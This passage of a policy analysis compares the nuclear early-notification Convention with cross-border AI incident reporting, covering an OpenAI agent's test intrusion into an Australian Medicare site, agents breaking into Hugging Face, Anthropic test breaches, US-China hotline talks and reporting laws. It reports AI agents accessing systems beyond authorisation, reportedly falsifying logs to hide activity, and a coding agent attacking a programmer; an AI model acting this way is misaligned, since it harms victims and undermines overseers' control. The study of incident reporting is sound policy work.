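Hostilities between Iran and the United States resumed in the summer. According to Today.Az's *IAEA* (2026), Grossi said on 10 July that the Agency had not observed or confirmed any direct attack on Bushehr, only strikes nearby. Al Jazeera then reported that American strikes had damaged the plant. Iran's state broadcaster Press TV denied this on 17 July in *No enemy strike hit Bushehr nuclear plant; media claims unfounded* (2026). Grossi spoke a week before the denial, so his remark cannot settle whether the plant was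 damaged. A state broadcaster's denial is also weak evidence, though a government under attack would usually want to publicize damage to a civilian reactor.

### Is an attack an accident?

If a missile had broken open the Bushehr reactor, Iran could have claimed that no "accident" had occurred and that the Convention did not require it to warn Kuwait or Qatar. The word "accident" gives this argument some support, as it does in the case of sabotage, and so do events before the Convention was drafted. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and in 1985 the IAEA's General Conference had passed a resolution on armed attacks against nuclear installations. The drafters therefore knew about such attacks in 1986 and could have mentioned them in the Convention.

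The 1986 treaty's drafters could also have excluded attacks. The 1963 Vienna Convention on liability relieves a plant operator of responsibility for a nuclear incident caused directly by armed conflict, which suggests that its drafters thought an act of war could cause such an incident and that any exception had to be express. The 1986 treaty has no such exception, and Article 1 applies to "any accident". The argument from the treaty's purpose is as strong for attacks as it is for sabotage. The better reading is that the treaty covers attacks, although no court has decided the point. War also does not automatically suspend a treaty.

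A greater difficulty is that the Convention puts the duty to notify on the wrong state, or at least on only one of the states that should have it. Iran would have to notify because the reactor at Bushehr is Iranian. The state that fired the missile would have no duty under Article 2, since the reactor is neither its facility nor under its control, even though it knew the target and time before anyone else. It could have given Gulf states minutes or hours of warning that Iran could not, but no military planner would readily announce a strike in advance.

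The attacked state also has a new reason to withhold information. Under Article 5, it is to report the nature of the accident, its likely development and the protective measures planned. An enemy could use much of this to judge whether its strike had worked. Iran could mark the details as confidential, but the IAEA must pass them to any party that asks, and the United States and Israel are both parties.

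A government that would embarrass itself by reporting an accident in peacetime can embarrass its enemy by reporting an attack in war. Iran therefore announced the strikes promptly, and Russia and Ukraine both hurry to report attacks on Zaporizhzhia. Iran told the Agency much less about the damage inside its sites.

### When monitoring replaces admission

Instruments, satellite images and resident experts have made it much harder to hide a large release than it was in 1986. What they can establish varies a good deal:

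| Case | Established without an admission | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ruthenium, 2017 | A large release, its rough size and region, the type of fuel | The exact plant, the cause, who knew |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | Fission products in a nearby city | The device, the sequence of events, the reason the stations stopped |
| Zaporizhzhia, since 2022 | The plant's condition and the time of each power cut | Who fired, in most cases |
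| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Damaged buildings, normal radiation abroad | The condition of material inside the damaged sites |

Most of this information came too late to serve as a warning. The ruthenium probably escaped on 25 or 26 September 2017, and laboratories raised the first alert six or seven days later. If the cloud had been a thousand times stronger, gamma detectors in Romania would have sounded an alarm, but only after people there had begun breathing it. If the plant had sent a message on the first day, they would have had about three days' warning.

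Monitoring is better at showing that no release has occurred. During the attacks on Iran, radiation readings in neighbouring countries were normal, so their governments had a reason not to hand out iodine or stop people drinking desalinated seawater, and they did not have to trust Tehran.

To prove that a state broke the Convention, its neighbours must show what officials knew and when they chose to keep quiet, which instruments almost never reveal. In the Soviet case, that evidence came years later from Politburo minutes. Ruthenium caught on an air filter can identify the kind of reactor that burned the fuel, but it cannot show whether a manager at Mayak telephoned Moscow. Five years after Hopp and colleagues matched the fuel, no government had accepted responsibility for the release.

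## AI incidents that crossed borders, and the rules for reporting them, 2024 to 2026

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, retrieved non-public files from an Australian government website. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. OpenAI learned in August what its agent had done and told the Australian government on 10 September, before anyone in Australia had noticed.

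When ruthenium drifted over Europe in 2017, laboratories could measure the cloud without Russia's help. No comparable monitoring network exists for AI agents. The evidence of an intrusion is in the website's logs and the records of the company that builds and operates the model, and in the Medicare case nobody looked at either for weeks.

### Eighty-three days

OpenAI had asked the agent about public spending on medicine in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government presented to parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what happened next. The table uses Australian Eastern time, which puts the event early on 19 June.

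| Step | Date | Days since the event | Days since OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieves the files | 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | 0 | – |
| OpenAI's security team documents the incident | by 12 August | at most 55 | 0 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | 83 | at least 28 |
| Agency staff read the email | 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | 84 | at least 29 |
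| The agency takes the site offline | 15 September, 6 p.m. | 88 | at least 33 |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 92 | at least 37 |

Notification therefore came 83 days after the event and at least 28 days after OpenAI learned of it. The Soviet silence after Chernobyl lasted about a thirtieth of those 83 days, although the danger was far greater.

Most of the delay came from not knowing what had happened. OpenAI had records of what the agent did in June, but nobody examined them until the company began reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" later in the summer. Brukhanov's staff at Chernobyl, by contrast, could not have read the true radiation level off their meters.

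The following four weeks are harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false report would have wasted the agency's time. But Services Australia could have taken the site offline after a two-line message saying that an agent had probably entered it, and OpenAI could have sent the details later.

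The warning then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI had emailed a public address for tips about security flaws. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, although it also had a security centre staffed around the clock. Staff read the email after 35½ hours and started checking its claim after the weekend. They confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, rated the incident "low" in impact, and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, half an hour before they took the site down. The government's AI Safety Institute, set up earlier that year, heard only on Saturday, after a ministerial adviser had asked whether anyone had told it.

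Officials weren't in a hurry to tell the public either. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. By then the site had been offline for three days, so publicity would no longer have helped anyone exploit the flaw there. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month.

The direct harm seems to have been small. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The stronger reason for an earlier warning is that the weakness stayed open for 88 days, and a criminal could have found it too in that time.

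### What OpenAI told parliament

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October after Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to do so. Kwon began with an apology (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026) and did not defend the delay. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

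He also said that staff chose the mailbox because they had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to testimony quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Security researchers normally do the same when they find a flaw in somebody else's website. That approach was wrong here because OpenAI's own system had broken in, and the victim was a foreign government.

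Kwon agreed that Australia "might not have" discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company had found activity on at least five federal and state government websites, and had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents took actions their users did not intend. It was spending over 500,000 US dollars a day to have its own models search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. It is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so it may find events older than the Medicare breach.

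OpenAI handled a later case much better. In the week before the hearing, it told the state government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. Kwon credited a new system that monitors models in real time during tests and sets off an alarm if they misuse the internet. He did not make clear whether the 48 hours ran from the event or from the alarm, but with real-time monitoring the two should be close together. This suggests that monitoring its agents saved the company far more time than writing notices faster could have.

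OpenAI's disclosure got it into trouble with the Australian government. A government task force is considering whether the company broke the law on computer intrusions, and ministers called its conduct "utterly unacceptable". A company that found a similar breach and kept quiet would probably have avoided this. The anger was justified, but other developers will have noticed what happened to OpenAI after it sent its email. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and is considering mandatory reporting, which would at least create consequences for keeping quiet. Kwon said OpenAI would welcome a reporting duty because it would set "clear expectations".

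Anthropic, a rival American developer, told the same committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody outside the company can repeat the search.

### Hugging Face, Anthropic and Tencent

OpenAI started its review because of a break-in the month after the Medicare breach. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for users worldwide. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* puts the number of agents at nearly 700. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

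This time the victim, Hugging Face, gave public notice three days after the attack ended. OpenAI identified itself as the source seven days after the attack ended, so a duty to notify that began when the developer learned of the attack would have been useless as a warning to Hugging Face, which already knew. OpenAI could still usefully explain that the intruders were agents in a test that had gone wrong rather than criminals or a foreign intelligence service.

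This is only loosely a cross-border incident, since both companies are American. It belongs here because it prompted the searches that uncovered the foreign cases and because, as at Forsmark, the people affected raised the alarm before the party responsible came forward.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured security tests. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the public may have learned of the earliest one nearly four months after it happened. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

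In another case, an outside security team with roots in California reported in October that a "fleet" of agents linked to Tencent, the Chinese technology company, was seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" but denied any deliberate targeting, and said the activity came from tests of other companies' models. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, who thinks Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation".

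The Tencent report is the closest parallel in 2026 to Sweden's detection of fallout from Chernobyl. Researchers outside the company noticed a pattern of behaviour, traced it to Tencent, and obtained a partial admission. But an agent that visits one website once, as a test question might lead it to do, leaves much less of a pattern than a fleet of agents.

### The reporting laws

Governments began writing AI incident reporting into law before any of these cases came to light. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers of general-purpose models a detailed way to meet the Act's requirements. California followed in 2025 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York with its RAISE Act.

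| Rule | Trigger | Clock | Addressee | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm, from learning that the model was involved | As above | None of its own | Voluntary |
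| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | A "serious incident" | Usually 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Authorities of the member state where it occurred | Set by member states | Waiting for the postponed high-risk rules |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; if lives are in danger, an appropriate authority | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
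| New York, RAISE Act | Closely follows California's | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | From 1 January 2027 |

The reporting duty in Article 73 has little to apply to until the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect, and the European Union delayed those rules when it amended the Act in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028.

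The AI Act's reporting triggers are much more concrete than the Convention's "radiological safety significance". An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

California's definition has four parts. Three require that something terrible has already happened:

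- somebody tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and this results in death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars' damage.

The fourth part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

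The Medicare breach falls well short of California's first three tests, and nothing public suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. The breach doesn't clearly meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident either. The code of practice comes closer to covering it, because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. If that clause applied, OpenAI's report would have been due in Brussels by 17 August at the latest. But OpenAI could have argued that the breach was not serious, or that the Act didn't cover an unreleased model used in an internal test.

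The Hugging Face incident is a closer call under California law. VOA reports that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If they did this to evade OpenAI's monitoring rather than the victim's, the fourth part of the definition might apply.

All the deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so they would have cut only part of the Medicare delay. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied to the breach from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August, saving 26 of the 83 days. Counting from awareness is fair to developers, which can't report what they don't know, but it also rewards them for looking less carefully.

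Older data breach laws don't fill the gap, because they generally require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, gives it 72 hours to do so after becoming aware of the breach. Services Australia had not noticed the breach, so it could not have reported it.

None of these rules requires anyone to warn an affected foreign state. Article 73 of the EU AI Act comes closest. Under it, an American developer would have to report a serious incident in the Netherlands to the Dutch authorities, who would have to notify the European Commission. The law will therefore provide something like a cross-border warning within the EU, although it will come from a company rather than a government. It will not require anyone to warn countries outside the EU, such as Australia, Brazil or Japan.

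California's emergency office is allowed but not required to forward reports to the federal government, and no provision covers sending them further. The 24-hour rule tells developers to inform whichever authority is "appropriate" to the incident. Legislators almost certainly meant domestic police and public safety agencies, though one could try to read the rule more broadly.

### Common definitions at the OECD, a forum at the United Nations

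International organisations have worked more on describing AI incidents than on warning of them. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, published *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* in 2024. The paper distinguishes an AI incident, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, from an AI hazard, in which it could plausibly do so. A flaw that an agent finds but doesn't exploit would be a hazard. The California and EU laws mostly leave out such near misses.

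*Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, published by the OECD in 2025, lists 29 items that a report might contain, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses the framework. No government has to use it. If many did, a regulator in Canberra could at least compare its cases with those in Brussels, much as the severity scale for nuclear events gave governments common terms for describing them.

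The organisation also runs a public monitor of AI incidents, compiled from news reports. The monitor is useful for counting and studying incidents, but it cannot give a government early notice because an event enters it only after journalists have written about it. The Medicare breach, for example, could not have appeared there before late September.

The Group of Seven's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, agreed in 2023, asks companies to work towards sharing information about incidents with each other and with governments.

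In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments can use the Dialogue to exchange lessons from past incidents, but the resolution does not oblige them to report any. Neither body has a duty officer to take calls at night, and no organisation does for AI what the IAEA's centre in Vienna does for reactors.

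### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have the only agreement between governments that is specifically about warning each other of AI incidents, and almost none of its content has been published. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, pressed for a communication channel when he met Chinese officials over the weekend of 19 and 20 September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The news site Arab48 (2026) reported after the summit that the talks covered uncontrolled behavior by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

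Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the idea in Washington a few days later. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the whole commitment from the White House fact sheet: "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry used nearly the same sentence but kept "AI". The leaders also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

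Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline or names an office at either end. Officials were supposed to settle the details around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Bessent gave the fullest description of the channel's purpose in a speech in New York the week before. He said it would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, which relays the Indian newspaper The Hindu, gives a similar account.

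The Shenzhen meeting produced friendly statements but little about the channel. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks. In its official summary, China promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

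Back in Washington, Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about them. Bessent said the same day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) do not mention the incident channel. VOA later pointed out that the military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

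This evidence is not enough to call the channel empty, because governments often keep the working details of hotlines private, and officials may have exchanged telephone numbers without announcing it. Still, publishing the trigger for a call lets others tell whether a government should have called.

Specialists disagree about what that trigger should be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent did to a Chinese ministry what OpenAI's agent did to Medicare, Washington would have to notify Beijing under Triolo's trigger but not under Chan's.

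One strong argument for the lower threshold is that, between two nuclear powers, an intrusion that does no damage can still be dangerous if the victim misreads it, so the harm done is a poor test of whether to call. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked how either government would convince the other that agents inside its sensitive infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. The Straits Times quotes him as calling a hotline "a step in the right direction" for this reason. But if agents stray as often as OpenAI's list of more than 100 organisations suggests, the officials at each end might soon stop treating the calls as urgent.

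A call to say "that was our agent, and it was an accident" also differs from a warning about a radioactive plume. The receiving government may already know about the intrusion and mainly want to know who was responsible. It has to decide whether to believe the caller, because a hostile government would say the same thing after a deliberate attack. Logs from the developer could support the claim, but they might reveal how its models work or what it was testing. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect such sensitive information.

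He also thought each government first needs a domestic rule requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents, or it will have nothing to pass on. The United States has no such general federal law. In California, companies report to the state government, and in New York they will report to a financial regulator. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese government website in June, the White House could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI chose to tell the White House. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done for most of the summer.

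## What the nuclear convention suggests for AI incidents

The nuclear Convention is the obvious model for an agreement on AI incidents, because it deals with dangers that begin in one country and harm another. The argument for copying it has five premises:

1. An AI system run from one country can harm another before anyone there notices.
2. A warning lets the affected country reduce the harm.
3. The developer or its government knows first.
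4. Whoever knows first has reasons to stay silent.
5. A treaty duty changes what they do.

If all five are true, states should promise to warn each other of AI incidents as they did for reactor accidents. All five are true of some incidents, but the last has the least support.

### Testing the premises

The premise that victims may not notice the harm fits the Medicare breach well, since nobody in Australia had noticed it when OpenAI wrote 83 days later. An agent that copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. But the incidents governments fear most would be obvious. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers, the staff would know within minutes that something was wrong, but not why. The premise is strongest for quiet intrusions and for the theft of a model, which the thief might use against another country months later.

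A radioactive plume takes hours or days to travel, so people can shelter before it arrives. An AI agent can reach a website on the other side of the world in under a second, so a warning will nearly always come after the first harm. It can't recover copied files, just as a warning in 1986 could not have kept caesium off Swedish soil. But it can still stop a continuing intrusion, or lead the owner to close a weakness before a criminal finds it. Services Australia took its site offline less than six days after OpenAI's email.

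*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a "detection asymmetry". For most types of AI incident, developers are almost the only ones who can see the early signs, and they have the least institutional incentive to report them. But developers often don't know what is in the evidence they hold. In 2026, OpenAI left records of the Medicare breach unread for weeks, and Hugging Face knew about the July attack before OpenAI did. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it has no records of what the model does on other people's machines.

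**Reasons for silence.** A company that reports an intrusion may attract investigators, lose customers and help its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless disclosed incidents that outsiders might never have found, perhaps because a reputation for candour is valuable to a company that sells to governments. Their disclosures are little evidence about companies that have disclosed nothing, which may have had no incidents, may not have looked for any, or may be hiding what they found.

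There is little evidence from nuclear accidents that a legal duty makes governments report. Japan reported within hours in 2011, but only after the IAEA had telephoned, and nobody can know what it would have done without the Convention. No government has accepted responsibility for the ruthenium released in 2017. There is better evidence that the Convention helped willing governments report faster, because it gave them a reason to staff contact points, agree on forms and practise.

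A duty to report should have more effect on companies under national law than on states, because a court can fine a developer but could not have fined the Soviet Union. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin argue that Washington and Beijing must first obtain the necessary information from their own companies. They point out that American bills on incident reporting have stalled in Congress, and that the accord AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not require them to report to regulators.

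Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, also consider domestic reporting underdeveloped, but they would set up the channel now because negotiating one takes time. They are probably right to put the channel first, since a telephone line and a form cost little and the two governments could use them as soon as better reporting laws take effect. Until then, the channel can carry only what the governments discover themselves and what companies choose to tell them.

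### Where AI differs from fallout

Instruments abroad can detect a large radioactive release, but there is no comparable network for detecting stray AI agents. A victim can usually tell from its logs which internet addresses sent requests, but not whose model was behind them, and many organisations delete old logs to save space. A developer that hides an intrusion is therefore much less likely to be caught than a state that hides a large release.

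A reactor also stays in one place under one government's licence, while an AI system may involve several countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model that anyone can download. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company may be liable at home, but what the American developer owes is legally unsettled. If the chatbot also had users in a third country, the Convention's phrase "under its jurisdiction or control" could be read as requiring both governments to warn that country, or as allowing each to leave the warning to the other.

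Harm from AI may also build up from many events that are each too small to report. One unintended action by an agent might justify an email to a website's owner, but the hundred or more that OpenAI has disclosed suggest a fault that every government should know about. Article 1 of the Convention applies to individual accidents, so an AI agreement that copied it would not cover a pattern of small events.

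The details of an AI incident are also more sensitive than those of a nuclear accident. Outside wartime, wind speeds and iodine readings are of little use to an enemy. But a message explaining how an agent got into a government website shows any reader how to repeat the intrusion until someone fixes the flaw. It may also reveal how the developer trains or tests its models. The IAEA can safely relay a nuclear warning to well over a hundred governments, but nobody should circulate the details of an unfixed software flaw that widely.

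### A draft clause and the Medicare breach

A clause modelled closely on Articles 1 and 2 of the Convention might read as follows:

> A State Party shall forthwith notify another state if an AI system acts without authorization, or is likely to do so, and this has affected or may affect that state in a way that could be of safety significance for it. This duty covers AI systems operated by the State Party or by a person or company under its jurisdiction or control. In the notification, the State Party shall give the nature and time of the event. It shall promptly provide any available information that would help the affected state limit the consequences.

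The table applies it to the Medicare breach.

| Words in the clause | Facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "under its jurisdiction or control" | OpenAI is an American company | Met |
| "acts without authorization" | The agent retrieved non-public files | Met |
| "has affected … another state" | The website belongs to the Australian government | Met |
| "could be of safety significance" | The agent saw aggregate statistics and file names; Services Australia rated the impact "low" | Disputable |
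| "the State Party shall" | OpenAI held the facts, and the clause does not bind it | Fails |
| "forthwith" | The clock could start on 19 June, on 12 August or when Washington heard | Unclear |
| "notify the affected state" | An email to a public mailbox would count | Met, but too weak |

The dispute over significance repeats the nuclear convention's old problem with the phrase "radiological safety significance". An American official who wanted to stay silent could cite the victim's own rating. The better reading is that a way into a national health insurer's website *could* have led to something worse, so the duty to notify would apply. But the nuclear convention's forty-year record suggests that a reluctant government would choose the other reading and that nobody could make it change its mind.

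The gap over who must act is more serious. The nuclear Convention has the same gap, but it matters less there because most governments regulate reactors closely. Since no general federal law makes American developers report incidents, the United States could have complied fully with the draft clause while Australia heard nothing until September.

### How other agreements handle the same problems

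The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, have a better trigger. Governments revised them in 2005, after China was slow to report the outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS. Under a decision chart in an annex, a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza always requires notification. For most other events, officials assess whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If at least two of these four conditions are met, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment.

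The same method would have worked for the Medicare breach. The impact was small, but it was unexpected for an agent to break into a government website during a test. Once OpenAI knew that its agents had entered other sites, there was also a clear risk of similar intrusions in other countries. Those two positive answers would have been enough to require notification, despite the low impact rating.

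The regulations also allow the WHO to act on unofficial reports, such as news stories, and ask the government concerned to verify them. The government must at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours. If it refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other states. The nuclear Convention has no equivalent, which is why Russia could answer the IAEA's question about ruthenium by citing a press statement.

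These powers help, but governments don't always meet the deadlines. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities about it the next day and received information on 3 January, which was after the deadline but much sooner than any answer about the ruthenium.

In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. They also agreed to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction, and to use the hotline between their capitals for urgent messages. The agreement addressed a different danger, that the other side would misunderstand an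 incident, so even one that harmed nobody could require notification.

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposes a similar "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" between the United States and China. In one scenario, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that whatever the drone does is unintended. In another, China learns that a civilian AI system in a third country is trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure, and China has minutes to coordinate with Washington. Ruhl would accept either a new hotline or an explicit agreement to discuss AI on the existing ones.

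The existing lines look inadequate for the second scenario. Karson and Koh report that a call on the telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice. They add that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Ruhl acknowledges that China has ignored crisis lines, but he also cites a reported success in 2020, when American officials used the defence link to reassure China that they were not planning a surprise attack.

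Ruhl also suggests that the two countries could notify each other of major AI training runs, much as the 1971 agreement covered missile launches. This part of the analogy is weaker because the other side's warning systems can already see a missile launch, so announcing it reveals little and prevents a dangerous mistake. A training run is much harder to detect from outside, so announcing one would be a concession.

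The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's convention on industrial accidents, signed in Helsinki in 1992, sets the kind of numerical thresholds that the nuclear drafters left out. Its annex lists hazardous substances with quantities, such as 25 tonnes of chlorine. A site counts as a hazardous activity if it holds at least the listed quantity and an accident there could affect another country. The state must tell its neighbours about such sites in advance. If an accident at one affects or could affect another country, the state must notify the affected parties "without delay". The treaty does not cover nuclear accidents or military installations.

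The quantities determine which *sites* are dangerous, and officials can check them years before anything goes wrong, rather than having to measure a leak during an emergency. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already sort models in a similar way, by the amount of computation used to train them. That is a reasonable way to decide which developers must have a contact point and a reporting plan, but a poor guide to which incidents matter, because the amount of computation does not predict which websites a model's agents will enter.

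### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt so far to work out when an AI incident should lead to an international response. They began with 27 possible considerations, taken from AI laws and from fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight criteria, which an official applies in order:

1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident?
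2. Is the incident outside the agreed scope, for example because it is military?
3. Is it on a short list that calls for escalation at once, before anyone has confirmed harm? The list includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, theft of a dangerous model's weights, and an AI system that has evaded its developer's control.
4. Is it part of a pattern of related events?
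5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is the harm on a five-level scale?
6. Is it spreading across borders in a way that needs coordination to contain?
7. Could it cause irreversible harm beyond the country where it occurred?
8. If it was a near miss, does it reveal a risk that other developers or countries share?

An official can reach one of three results. "Escalate" means mobilizing an international response, "alert" means sending information or offering support, and "discard" means that no international action is needed. The team applied the criteria to ten documented incidents.

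| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news articles written with AI | Escalate |
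| A Russian-linked network of over 280 websites seeded AI training data with disinformation | Escalate |
| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, an AI agent platform, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which the role of AI was unconfirmed | Discard |
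| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The researchers also changed details of each incident, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change. From the whole exercise they identify four design patterns that cause officials to miss incidents:

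- *Waiting for confirmed harm.* A developer can see that somebody has stolen its model, but not what the thief does with it. If the rules require proof of harm, the report comes too late.
- *Judging each event alone.* Many small harms with a common cause never reach the threshold.
- *Borrowing thresholds from legal texts.* An official with an hour to decide can't easily determine whether an event breached EU law on fundamental rights.
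- *Looking only for sudden events.* The harm to ChatGPT users had no starting moment, so a rule about incidents does not fit it. The researchers suggest setting a normal level for such harms and reporting increases above it.

The exercise shows that people can apply the criteria to real cases and that this reveals faults in existing laws. It can't show how often the criteria give the right answer, since there is no independent list of incidents that deserved an international response. The same team designed the criteria and judged the cases, and it acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some of them differently. The team also worked from public descriptions written after the events, while an official using the criteria in the first hours would know much less. The ten cases aren't fully independent, because the Russian website network also appears in the database entries for the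 Russian influence campaign.

Three of the five escalated cases are state operations, and two are harms that built up among large numbers of users. None is an accident in which a system went wrong on its own. Karson and Koh would keep "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" out of a channel between Washington and Beijing, and they also exclude harms that develop slowly, so hardly any of the five would qualify for it. An official could use the criteria to decide what deserves international attention but would still need a separate rule for deciding whom to tell.

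The researchers finished their work before the Medicare breach. Under their criteria, it would warrant at least an alert, since the near miss revealed a risk that other countries shared. It would require immediate escalation if an agent that breaks into a website during a test has "evaded the control" of its developer. Careful officials could disagree about what that phrase covers, so the list of automatic triggers needs definitions as precise as the health regulations' list of diseases.

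### Seven design choices

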